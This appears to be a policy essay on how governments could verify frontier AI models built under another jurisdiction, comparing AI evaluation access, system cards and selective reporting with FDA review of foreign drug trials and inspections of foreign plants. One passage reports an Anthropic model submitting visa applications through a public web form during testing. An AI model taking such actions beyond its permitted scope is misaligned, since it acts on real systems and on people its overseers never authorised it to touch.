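# Verifying AI models developed under another jurisdiction: what drug regulators' practice abroad offers and where it fails

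## What an evaluator without legal power over a developer has to establish

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and people use them nearly everywhere. A government that wants to know what such a model can do, or whether its developer tested it properly, must therefore often examine the work of a company its courts cannot reach. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, because many of the drugs they license come from factories and clinical trials abroad. Their methods include evidence files, visits to foreign plants, agreements with other regulators and penalties for false data. How well these methods carry over to AI depends on what an outside evaluator (any public or private body, other than the developer, that tests a model or checks the developer's claims) needs to find out,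 and on what it can do when the developer refuses to cooperate.

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had no access to Mythos 5.1, a new model from the San Francisco company Anthropic. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic appeared to have agreed. The institute could do little, because leading developers had let it test their models before release voluntarily. It could not demand a copy of the model, make Anthropic's engineers answer questions, read the company's internal test records or fine it for withholding access. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to *US reverses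 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two reports came seventeen days apart, and the US government made both decisions. An EU evaluator would have somewhat more power, since the EU's AI Act binds foreign companies that offer models there, but it could not enter and inspect an office in San Francisco either.

### What there is to test

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts repeatedly during training to improve the model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let outsiders use the closed model only through an API, an interface through which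 a program sends text and receives the model's reply. The developer runs this interface and can place filters in front of the model or change which model answers, and the user usually has no way to tell.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. To measure a dangerous ability, testers might set the model to break into a practice computer network and count how often it succeeds. The count depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to succeed through better prompts, better tools and more attempts. If a model breaks in on 4 per cent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of breaking in at least once in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent. A developer could truthfully publish either figure for the same model.

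Small tests also give false reassurance. If 20 attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row. A cap on the number of queries an evaluator may send therefore limits how low a success rate it can rule out.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside testers' access into three grades. Black-box access lets testers question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Most outside evaluators get black-box access, with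 little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues consider the main danger of these limits to be false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous ability that the model has.

Developers have reasons to limit the access they give. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities the model returns, and one that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Supervising testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, can probably deal with most of these problems. That seems plausible if the developer trusts the evaluator,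 but less so if the evaluator answers to a rival government.

Most frontier developers write a model report, which describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. The published version is often called a system card. This report is the natural place for an outside evaluator to start, and it is the closest thing in AI to the evidence file that a drug company submits, but the developer decides what goes into it.

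### Three questions

An evaluator who has a model report and API access must still establish whether the tested model is the one in use, whether the reported results are true and complete, and whether the model was built, guarded and used as the developer says.

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose the developer reports two break-ins in fifty attempts on the practice network. The evaluator obtains a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, and proof that the model behind the API has the same fingerprint as the one the developer tested. This establishes which model is in use, but the developer may still have run five batches of fifty attempts and reported the one with the fewest break-ins. So the evaluator repeats the test with its own tools, gets three break-ins in fifty, and accepts that the developer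 reported honestly. Neither check would reveal that a copy of the weights is on a badly protected server, or that the company's engineers have worked for months with a version that has no filters. An inspector who spent a week on the premises might discover both, but would still not know whether the following week's update had put a different model behind the API.

Each of these gaps has occurred in practice. Developers frequently give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They have good reason to, because filters can hide what the underlying model can do, but the public uses a different version. The public version also changes. After a weeks-long shutdown in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable came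 back with new guardrails and handed requests to weaker models more often, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Any tests of Fable from before the shutdown were therefore of a version no longer on offer.

Checking that a report is complete is harder than checking that it is true, because an evaluator can rerun only the tests the report describes. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outsiders keep stable access to a model version even after newer ones replace it. This access lets them repeat the published tests and makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

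In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted twenty visa applications through a public web form during testing, one in May and nineteen in August. The department had processed none of them, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). An evaluator examining Anthropic's released models would not have discovered this conduct inside the company, and the public account rests on what the company disclosed. The White House then declared such reporting mandatory for all AI companies but did not specify a penalty for failing to report.

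### How a drug regulator works, and why foreign companies submit to it

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and other countries have their own regulators. The company submits a dossier that covers the drug's chemistry, laboratory and animal studies, trials in patients, and how and where it will make the drug. The regulator's scientists read the dossier and send back questions. At the FDA, they often redo the company's statistical analyses using individual patients' records.

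Inspectors also visit factories and some of the hospitals that ran the trials, and compare the original records there with the dossier. In the factories they check for good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making a medicine the same way every time and recording how. The regulator then approves the drug for particular uses, rejects it or asks for more evidence. After approval, doctors and companies report side effects, inspectors return, and companies must get the regulator's approval before making major changes to their manufacturing process. If later evidence is unfavorable, the regulator can take the drug off the market.

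These stages match the three questions fairly well, and no regulator substitutes one stage for another. Controls on manufacturing changes and laboratory tests of individual batches link the drug on the pharmacy shelf to the drug in the trials. Regulators review the dossier and the patient records to check whether the results are true and complete, and they use inspections to check how the company behaves.

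The FDA has no authority in Hyderabad or Shanghai. A plant manager there can turn its inspectors away, and the agency cannot force entry. But it can keep the plant's products out of the United States, the most lucrative medicines market in the world, so the manager usually lets the inspectors in. This leverage works because nobody may sell a new drug until a regulator has seen the evidence for it, so silence or refusal costs the company money from the first day. In most countries the default for AI models is the opposite. The developer may release a model unless somebody stops it, so ignoring an evaluator does not by itself block the release.

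### What might move a foreign developer

Without that default, an evaluator has to find another reason for the developer to cooperate, or a way to do without its cooperation. There are five plausible sources of leverage.

Market access gives a government leverage over AI developers too, if it is prepared to make sales conditional on evidence. That leverage depends on the size of the market, and it is weak when the developer is not offering the model there. Britain was in this position with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

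An evaluator can also obtain access by contract, as CAISI does even in its own country. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than forty evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A foreign institute could sign similar agreements, and a large customer could include testing rights in a purchase contract. But a contract gives an evaluator only the access the developer agrees to, and only for as long as the developer continues to agree.

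The developer's home government may be able to order what a foreign evaluator can only request, and it may hold test results of its own. Thurnherr (2025), of King's College London, argued that the British and American institutes, as the ones with frontier companies in their countries, would serve their own interests by sharing certain kinds of information with their counterparts elsewhere, withholding others and deciding the rest case by case. The home government's actions can also cut off a foreign evaluator's access, as they would have in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the company's newest models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone, and it got the controls lifted only after private negotiations, according to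 the Cato Institute.

Publicity is an easier form of leverage. Frontier companies use outside test results to persuade customers and governments that their models are safe, so they want results from an evaluator with a good reputation, and that evaluator can announce when a developer turns it away. Publicity alone is probably weak. Newspapers in several countries reported that the British institute had been cut off, but as far as is publicly known, a change of mind in Washington restored its prospects.

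An evaluator who has a model's weights does not need the developer's consent to test it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run as many tests as they can pay for, study its internals and retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards. Negotiated access is unlikely to be better for measuring the model's ability. An evaluator can learn much less from the weights about where the training data came from, what the developer runs in-house, or whether the developer's hosted service of the same name uses the same weights.

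### "Just like an FDA drug"

The White House took up the comparison with medicines in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed that its first Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which AI models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He thought it "really quite likely" that the testing would extend to all AI companies, according to a Bloomberg report published in Claims Journal as *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

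The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains no such requirement. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. A separate clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. In CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams noted that a leaked draft had allowed 90 days, and doubted that the order would change much in practice because most of the large American developers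 already had testing agreements with CAISI.

In the Cato Institute's view, the June export controls turned a voluntary scheme into disguised licensing, with less due process than the FDA offers. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval of AI. Some members of Congress want explicit licensing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It is one of three frontier AI bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared in December.

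The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but did not publish the text. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public could not learn the thresholds, the models covered or the names of the trusted partners, among other things. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) added that it was also unknown whether the framework prevents American developers from sharing their models with foreign governments at all, a question that matters more to evaluators abroad.

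## Reviewing a foreign file: the FDA and the cancer drug sintilimab

In March 2021 Innovent Biologics, a company based in Suzhou, applied to the FDA for approval of a lung cancer drug called sintilimab. Innovent's American partner was Eli Lilly. The evidence that the drug worked came from one trial, run entirely in China, and the FDA had learned of that trial only when the main results were in. FDA reviewers in Maryland had to work out, mostly by reading documents, what had happened at 48 Chinese trial sites and whether it mattered to American patients.

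### From the summary to the patient

Drug companies send their evidence in a standard layout, the Common Technical Document, which American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on with the industry in 2000. It has five modules. Module 1 holds the forms and proposed labelling, which differ from country to country. Module 2 summarises Modules 3 to 5. Module 3 covers the drug's chemistry and manufacture, Module 4 the laboratory and animal studies, and Module 5 the trials in people. A company can send Modules 2 to 5 to several regulators with few changes.

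A reviewer might start with a claim in Module 2, such as that a drug delays tumour growth, and follow it to the full study report in Module 5. The report includes the protocol, which is the plan for the trial, and the plan for the statistical analysis. The accompanying datasets list each patient by code number, with a row for each scan, dose and side effect. The FDA requires the datasets in a standard format, so its statisticians can load them into their own software and rerun the company's analysis.

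Reviewers can also change the analysis. Suppose a patient switches to another drug before any scan shows the tumour growing. The company may stop counting that patient on the day of the switch, or it may count the switch as a failure of the drug. If the benefit disappears under the second method, the reviewers know that it depended on the company's choice of the first. Besides the datasets, there are the forms that the trial doctors filled in and the hospital's own medical records.

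The FDA can accept a foreign trial even if the company never filed an investigational new drug application (IND), the usual request to begin testing a drug in people in the United States. Under a federal rule, 21 CFR 312.120, such a trial must have followed good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials and protecting the people in them, and the FDA must be able to check the data on site if it thinks that necessary. Under FDA guidance (2012), a synopsis of the results is not enough, nor is a hospital's name and address alone. The agency may ask for patients' hospital records and disregard the trial if it cannot get them. If foreign law forbids the company to share them, it can request a waiver but must agree with the FDA on another way to validate the data. The company must also submit all its studies, including any that break these rules, because they may still reveal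 a danger.

An application that relies only on foreign trials must also meet 21 CFR 314.106, reproduced in FindLaw's *Foreign data* (2025). The data must apply to American patients and American medical practice, the doctors who ran the trial must have "recognized competence", and the FDA must be able to consider the data valid, if necessary by checking them through an inspection "or other appropriate means". Data from an entirely honest trial may still not apply to American patients. The agency applies these conditions flexibly, depending on the drug.

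### One trial in one country

Sintilimab is an antibody that blocks PD-1, a protein on immune cells that tumours use to avoid attack. In the trial, ORIENT-11, 266 patients with advanced lung cancer received sintilimab with chemotherapy and 131 received a placebo with chemotherapy. Half the sintilimab group lived at least 8.9 months without their cancer growing, compared with 5.0 months in the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 0.48, meaning that at any given time patients on sintilimab were getting worse or dying at about half the rate of those on placebo. The FDA's reviewers presented these figures to their advisers without disputing the results.

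Their main objection was that ORIENT-11 had compared sintilimab with chemotherapy alone. On 20 August 2018, three days before the first patient entered ORIENT-11, the FDA had given full approval to a similar drug, Merck's pembrolizumab, in combination with chemotherapy, after a trial in which it halved the death rate. American doctors therefore wanted to know how sintilimab compared with pembrolizumab. Harpreet Singh, who directed the FDA division that handled the application, argued in *FDA Opening Remarks* (2022) that nobody could have run ORIENT-11 in the United States, because doctors there would not have enrolled patients to receive the weaker treatment.

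The companies could fairly answer that they had designed the trial to win approval in China, where the pembrolizumab combination was not yet available when the trial began. But China approved that combination in March 2019, while the trial was running, and the new consent form that August still left it to the trial doctor to explain the alternatives.

The reviewers also objected to the endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether a trial succeeded. ORIENT-11 measured how long patients lived without their cancer growing, whereas similar drugs had been approved after trials showed that patients lived longer. The companies had recorded deaths but had not planned a formal test of survival, and 47 per cent of the placebo patients eventually switched to sintilimab, which makes any difference in survival harder to detect. The reviewers replied that other drugs of this type had extended survival despite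 such switching.

Innovent and Lilly later ran several survival analyses of their own. The FDA gave them little weight, for a statistical reason that also applies to tests of AI models. Each extra look at the data increases the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a benefit. Five evenly spaced looks, each at the usual 5 per cent threshold, produce a false positive about 14 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore divide the 5 per cent among the looks according to the information fraction, which is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned for the final analysis. ORIENT-11 had no planned number of deaths, so nobody could calculate the fraction. The reviewers considered the survival results "hypothesis-generating", meaning a reason to run another trial.

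The reviewers' doubts about the patients are less persuasive. The trial's patients had a median age of 61, against about 70 for Americans with this cancer. More of them were male, fewer were smokers, and 69 per cent took at least one herbal medicine, with unknown effects. But the patients in pembrolizumab's own trial, which recruited in 16 countries, did not closely resemble American patients either. In that trial, 2.3 per cent of patients were Black, against the roughly 15 per cent that the FDA gave for American patients. The companies' model of how the body processes sintilimab also suggested no important difference between Chinese and white patients, though the reviewers pointed out that it drew on only 39 Americans, none of whom had lung cancer.

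At the advisory committee's meeting in February 2022, one member asked why the placebo patients had done better than expected. A Lilly executive answered that patients in Asia tend to have slightly better outcomes. This supported the FDA's argument that an American trial might turn out differently.

### Doubts about truth and doubts about relevance

The reviewers could raise all of these objections from the file, and none involved a claim that anyone had invented data. To check the file's accuracy, FDA inspectors visited two of the 48 sites. They found that staff had failed to report some side effects and some other medicines patients were taking. According to the meeting transcript (FDA, 2022), the agency's inspection office thought the omissions were too few to change the trial's findings, and a reviewer told the committee that there was no evidence of fraud. When asked whether the FDA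 now considered the data validated, Singh called that "questionable" because nobody knew what inspectors would have found at the other 46 sites.

Visiting two of 48 sites reveals little about the rest. If five sites had falsified their records, two visits chosen at random would miss all five about 80 per cent of the time. The FDA tries to improve those odds by choosing sites according to risk. It also considers experience, because it trusts doctors more when their earlier data have stood up to inspection. The FDA had previously inspected ten of the 48 sites. Innovent described the sites' experience more favourably, saying that at least half had taken part in trials that led to American approvals (Mezher, 2022, *FDA officials, advisors cast doubt on foreign-only clinical strategy*). The reviewers also cited a 2016 Chinese government investigation that had found fraudulent or substandard data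 on a very large scale, but they did not know whether it had involved any of ORIENT-11's sites.

Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, said the agency prefers trials that run in several countries at once because reviewers can compare the countries with one another. A site that reports far fewer side effects than the rest stands out in the data. Such trials therefore help with both kinds of doubt, since they include patients like those in the United States and let reviewers check for dishonest reporting without sending an inspector.

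The committee voted 14 to 1 that the FDA should wait to decide until the companies had run another trial showing that the results applied to American patients. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) describes the members as convinced of the drug's efficacy and safety but not of its applicability to Americans. The dissenter thought a multinational trial was ideal but should not be a fixed requirement. In March the FDA rejected the application and, according to Eli Lilly, recommended a multinational trial that compared sintilimab with the standard treatment and measured survival.

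The burden of proof lay with the companies, so the FDA did not have to prove that sintilimab would work less well in Americans or that anyone in China had hidden anything. The decision also affected other companies, since the FDA knew of at least 25 cancer drug programmes running only in China. Pazdur worried that some companies might use foreign trials as a loophole to avoid comparing their drugs with the best treatment available in the United States.

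### American policy on Chinese data in 2025 and 2026

The rule on foreign data is still in force, and the FDA still accepts trials run only in China in some circumstances. In April 2025 it approved penpulimab, another PD-1 drug developed in China, for a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States. FDA inspectors had visited trial doctors in China, and three of the inspections were for a trial conducted exclusively there, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026). The approval fits what the FDA told its advisers in 2022, when it listed rare diseases and unmet medical needs among its reasons for flexibility. Sintilimab, by contrast, was the latest of several similar drugs for a common cancer.

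The FDA has also continued to insist on a survival benefit. On 15 November 2026 it rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug that the American company Summit Therapeutics had licensed from the Chinese company Akeso. Adding the drug to chemotherapy had delayed tumour growth or death by more than two months. Gardner (2026) reported in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* that, according to Summit, the agency considered this insufficient without longer survival. The objection was to the trial's results and did not depend on where the patients lived.

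Congress has been more hostile to where the data comes from. At the end of April 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved a draft report that would stop the FDA from considering data from trial sites in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea when a company asks to begin American trials. The report is not binding, and BioCentury's *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026) called the ban unlikely to survive. The law firm Hogan Lovells still suggested that companies might add data from other countries or move early trials to places such as Australia.

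In August two Republican congressmen asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had recently audited the trial site, according to BioSpace. Because the FDA usually visits only a few sites in each trial, such a rule would probably exclude most of the Chinese data the agency now receives. China's defenders can point to real changes that Bollyky (2026) described in testimony to Congress, including a crackdown on falsified data and the adoption of the international standard for trials in 2017.

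The FDA answered in September with a plan to spend more on overseeing foreign trial sites. Its officials wrote that this was "not a geopolitical statement" about any country's science. According to the trade publication Pharma Now, they will consider whether inspectors could have audited a site and seen its records, and the agency can withdraw an approval if the data behind it later prove invalid and the remaining evidence is too weak. The FDA's trust in a foreign file increasingly depends on inspectors' access.

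### What a model report contains

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, is one of the fuller model reports. It is well over a hundred pages long and covers tests of hacking, biological knowledge and deception, among many other things. It still resembles Module 2 of a drug dossier more than a whole dossier, because Anthropic describes the tests and gives the scores, but readers cannot trace a score to the individual attempts behind it.

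The EU asks for more in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models promise to send a model report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, normally by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, give the results of the relevant evaluations, and describe how the developer ran and scored them and elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the developer must supply more if the AI Office asks.

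| | Drug dossier | Model report under the EU Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fixed in advance | Protocol and statistical plan, dated before the results | Levels of acceptable risk, but not each test | Pass marks for some tests, without proof of when Anthropic set them |
| Raw records | Data on every patient, and hospital records on request | At least five random samples per evaluation, more on request | Excerpts that Anthropic selected |
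| Test settings | Dose, schedule and changes to the protocol | How the developer ran the test and elicited abilities | Described for many tests, seldom fully enough to repeat them |
| Failed runs | All studies, including those that break the FDA's rules | All results relevant to the main risks | Whatever Anthropic chose to include |
| Exact version | Specifications and batch records | A description of each version and how they differ | A dated model name |

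Five samples are useful, but a reviewer cannot recompute a result from them. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 40 hacking challenges, or 30 per cent, but in five of the failures a tool crash denied the model a fair chance. Leaving those out raises the score to 34 per cent. A reviewer with all 40 transcripts could find the crashes and correct the figure. Five transcripts drawn at random have only about an even chance of including a crash, and a reviewer who found one would not know how many more there were. The AI Office can ask for the rest, but a reviewer outside the EU has no such right and will usually have only the system card.

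That reviewer has an advantage over the FDA, which could never repeat a trial on 397 patients. Anyone with API access can repeat a public test of an AI model, often within a day, and may not need the developer's raw data to see whether a score is roughly right. This does not work for tests that developers keep private, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, or for versions without safeguards that the public cannot use. In those cases, a foreign reviewer must trust that the developer reported the score accurately, ran no other tests with worse results, and tested the same model it sells. The Code does have a separate form for evidence of a model's authenticity. If the developer distributes the weights, this evidence can be a fingerprint of the file, but for a model offered over a network, the web address of the service is enough.

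The greatest difference is in what the author commits to beforehand. The FDA set aside ORIENT-11's survival analyses because the companies had not planned them, and by that standard most results in a system card would be hypothesis-generating too. Developers publish safety frameworks that set out in advance how they will measure and limit severe risks. These could serve the purpose of a trial protocol, but at present they are too loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

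Relevance is also a problem here. Several of the twelve developers measured their own model's risk against that of competitors' models, which, as Stelling and colleagues point out, could let standards slip across the whole industry. The choice of comparison matters as much as it did for sintilimab. A model may give a novice much more help with a biological weapon than an internet search does, but almost no more than a rival model already on sale. A reviewer abroad has to decide which comparison answers its own government's question. It may also need tests in its own language, which the developer had no reason to run.

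### The case for dossiers, and its limit

Reading a dossier costs far less than sending inspectors overseas, and the same dossier can serve many countries, including those that cannot afford inspectors. For sintilimab, reading the dossier was enough to find every objection that decided the advisory committee's vote. A regulator can also review a dossier without legal power over the company that wrote it, provided that the company wants something from the regulator.

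It also creates a record, so a regulator can punish a company that submits a precise statement later found to be false. California's SB-53 applies part of this idea to AI. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A government elsewhere could make a similar rule for any developer that sells to it. To be enforceable, the rule would need precise statements, because a developer that has promised only to "consider" a measure can hardly break that promise.

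Any dossier is weak in that its author decides what goes into it. Staff on the ORIENT-11 trial never wrote down some side effects, and the FDA learned of them only because it sent inspectors. Reanalyzing the trial's data could not have recovered them. Drug regulators have narrowed the author's choice over the years by requiring companies to submit all their studies. Since 2005, leading medical journals have also refused to publish trials that were not in a public register before the first patient enrolled, so an outsider can often see that a trial took place even if its results never appear. AI developers have no comparable register for their tests, so a reader of a model report cannot tell how many runs were made to get a score.

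## Inspecting drug plants abroad, and what an inspection of an AI developer would examine

The FDA sends inspectors to factories as well as to trial sites such as those for sintilimab. In September 2023, 58 per cent of the plants registered to make drugs for Americans were outside the United States.

### When a plant refuses

Refusing an FDA inspection in the United States is a crime, and the agency can get a warrant. Abroad, it can rely only on its control over imports, which Congress strengthened in 2012. If a plant's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let the inspectors in, American law now deems the drugs made there adulterated, and the FDA can keep them out of the country without showing that anything is wrong with them.

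FDA officials said they could take action against a plant for even a partial refusal, such as stopping an inspector from photographing a piece of equipment, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDA can also demand records without visiting. It recently sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients that had refused such demands, according to *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

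The FDA carries out three main types of inspection. It may make a pre-approval inspection to check that a plant's records match the drug application and that the plant can make the drug properly. It can skip this inspection if the plant has already done well with a similar or more complex drug. Surveillance inspections are routine visits to plants whose drugs are already on sale. For-cause inspections respond to a specific concern, such as a run of complaints or an earlier violation that the company says it has corrected.

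For surveillance inspections, FDA staff rank the plants in their catalogue by risk, using factors such as a plant's record, the kind of drug it makes and the time since the last visit. They then work down the list as far as the number of available inspectors allows.

At the end of a visit, the inspectors give the managers a written list of any problems they observed, called a Form 483. The company normally replies within 15 working days, and FDA staff decide how serious the problems are. In 2019 they judged that 13 per cent of inspections called for official action. Official action may be a warning letter, which the agency publishes, or an import alert, which lets border staff detain a plant's shipments without examining them. *INTERPHEX 2026 Recap*, by the consultancy Global Key Solutions, notes that the agency can also issue either one without an inspection, for instance after a bad laboratory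 result or another regulator's findings.

### The heparin plant that nobody had inspected

Heparin stops blood from clotting, and hospitals use it in surgery and kidney dialysis. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, many of which come from China. Around the start of 2008, American patients began to have sudden allergic reactions and dangerous falls in blood pressure after injections of heparin sold by the American company Baxter. By April the FDA had reports of 81 deaths, but it could not tell how many the drug had caused because many of the patients were already very ill.

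The active ingredient in Baxter's heparin came from Changzhou SPL, a Chinese plant with an American majority owner. Chemists found that some batches contained oversulphated chondroitin sulphate, a much cheaper substance that was similar enough to heparin to pass the standard tests of the time. Someone very probably added it to save money.

Neither the FDA nor the Chinese drug regulator had inspected the plant, and each could have assumed that the other was overseeing it. When Baxter applied in 2004 to use the plant's heparin, FDA staff confused the plant with another in China that had a similar name and had already been inspected, so they approved the change without a visit. The Chinese regulator had not inspected the plant because it was registered as a chemical producer, not a drug manufacturer.

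The mix-up was less unusual than it sounds. A GAO official later told Congress that GAO had been raising concerns since 1997, including that the FDA did not know how many foreign plants it needed to inspect, according to RAPS.

When FDA inspectors finally visited the Changzhou plant in February 2008, they found that it had poor control over its suppliers and had not shown that its process removed impurities. The adulterant was probably added before the crude heparin reached the plant, somewhere among the workshops and traders that supplied it. Two of those traders refused the inspectors full access, and the FDA never established who was responsible. An inspection in 2004 might have exposed the weak control of suppliers, but it could hardly have found a contaminant that appeared years later and passed the laboratory tests.

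The FDA opened offices in China the same year and planned many more inspections there. Progress was slow, according to the trade article *FDA plans significant increase of GMP Inspections in China*.

### Too few inspectors, and too much notice

In fiscal 2023 the FDA made 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections, 36 per cent fewer in total than in 2019. Even in 2019 it made only about 1,700 inspections for about 4,200 sites. By fiscal 2024 its catalogue had grown to 4,619 sites, and it made 972 surveillance and for-cause inspections, according to RAPS. That year it inspected 34 per cent of the listed sites in India and 28 per cent of those in China, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*. At those rates, evenly spaced inspections would reach each site about every three years in India and every three and a half in China. But the agency chooses sites by risk, so some go much longer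 between inspections.

The main constraint on inspections abroad is a shortage of inspectors. Between October 2021 and June 2024 the FDA hired 105 drug inspectors into its general pool of about 230 posts and lost the same number. Seven of its nine inspector posts in China were vacant, as were four of seven in India. GAO heard of an inspector who left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to start work in China on Monday. Most inspectors had travelled alone, and one described being assaulted on a foreign trip. New recruits need two or three years' experience before they can inspect abroad by themselves, so an inspector who resigns can't be replaced quickly. In March 2026 the agency had 200 inspectors for human and animal drugs and planned to hire 45 more (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official*).

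Foreign plants have also had more time to prepare. American plants usually get no warning of a routine inspection, while foreign plants had up to 12 weeks, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). That is enough time to repaint a room, retrain staff or falsify a logbook.

The inspectors have also often relied on the plant for an interpreter. If an inspector asks a technician why she ran a test twice, someone who works for her employer may translate the answer. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) questioned whether inspections under these conditions were equivalent to American ones. The FDA designed a trial of independent interpreters in China, but told GAO in July 2025 that it could not start the trial without more resources.

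### Inspecting from a desk

During the pandemic, the FDA had to oversee foreign drug plants almost entirely without visiting them. It made three foreign inspections from March to October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. It demanded records instead, nearly 600 times in fiscal 2021 alone for work that would normally have been done by inspection. Records worked well for narrow questions. After finding hand sanitiser contaminated with methanol, the FDA sent about 700 demands to manufacturers to check whether they were testing for contaminants. Plants that ignored such demands or answered them badly could receive warning letters or be placed on import alert.

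Live video was less useful. The agency used it for only nine evaluations of foreign drug plants in three years. FDA staff worked through the night to match Asian office hours, and the wireless signal failed behind thick factory walls. The worst problem was that the company held the camera, so the inspectors saw only what it chose to show. They could not make it show more, because the law does not require a plant to take part in a video evaluation. All ten current and former inspectors GAO interviewed preferred to go in person except in limited circumstances, such as a drug application from a plant with a good record. A remote assessment also takes them about as long as an inspection, apart from the travel.

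### Arriving unannounced

In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India, and extended it to China in July 2023, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). An inspection counted as unannounced if the plant got no more than 72 hours' notice, and some plants got less than an hour. By May 2024 inspectors had made 94 such visits in India and 16 in China, along with 32 announced ones for comparison. During the first phase in India, they twice found another country's inspectors already at the plant, and once found that the plant had gone out of business. The FDA planned to complete about 250 visits of each kind before judging how much difference surprise made, and expected this to take several years.

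The FDA did not wait that long. In May 2025 it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants more widely and clarify its rules on inspectors refusing hotels and cars from the companies they inspect. It pointed out that foreign plants had serious deficiencies more than twice as often as American ones, even though the foreign plants had been warned of inspections. That is a reason to inspect foreign plants more rigorously, but it does not measure what unannounced inspections add, because the two groups of plants may differ in many other ways.

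The share of inspections that were unannounced rose at the FDA's India office from 47 per cent in fiscal 2025 to 87 per cent in fiscal 2026 as of August, and at its China office from 19 to 61 per cent, according to Miller and Zeta in *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*. The shares are a little misleading without the totals. The India office made 139 inspections in fiscal 2025 and only 76 in the part-year that followed, so about 65 were unannounced in each period. In China the number of unannounced inspections roughly doubled, from about 36 to about 70. An FDA official later said that unannounced drug inspections had risen in both countries over fiscal 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

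### Governments and shortages

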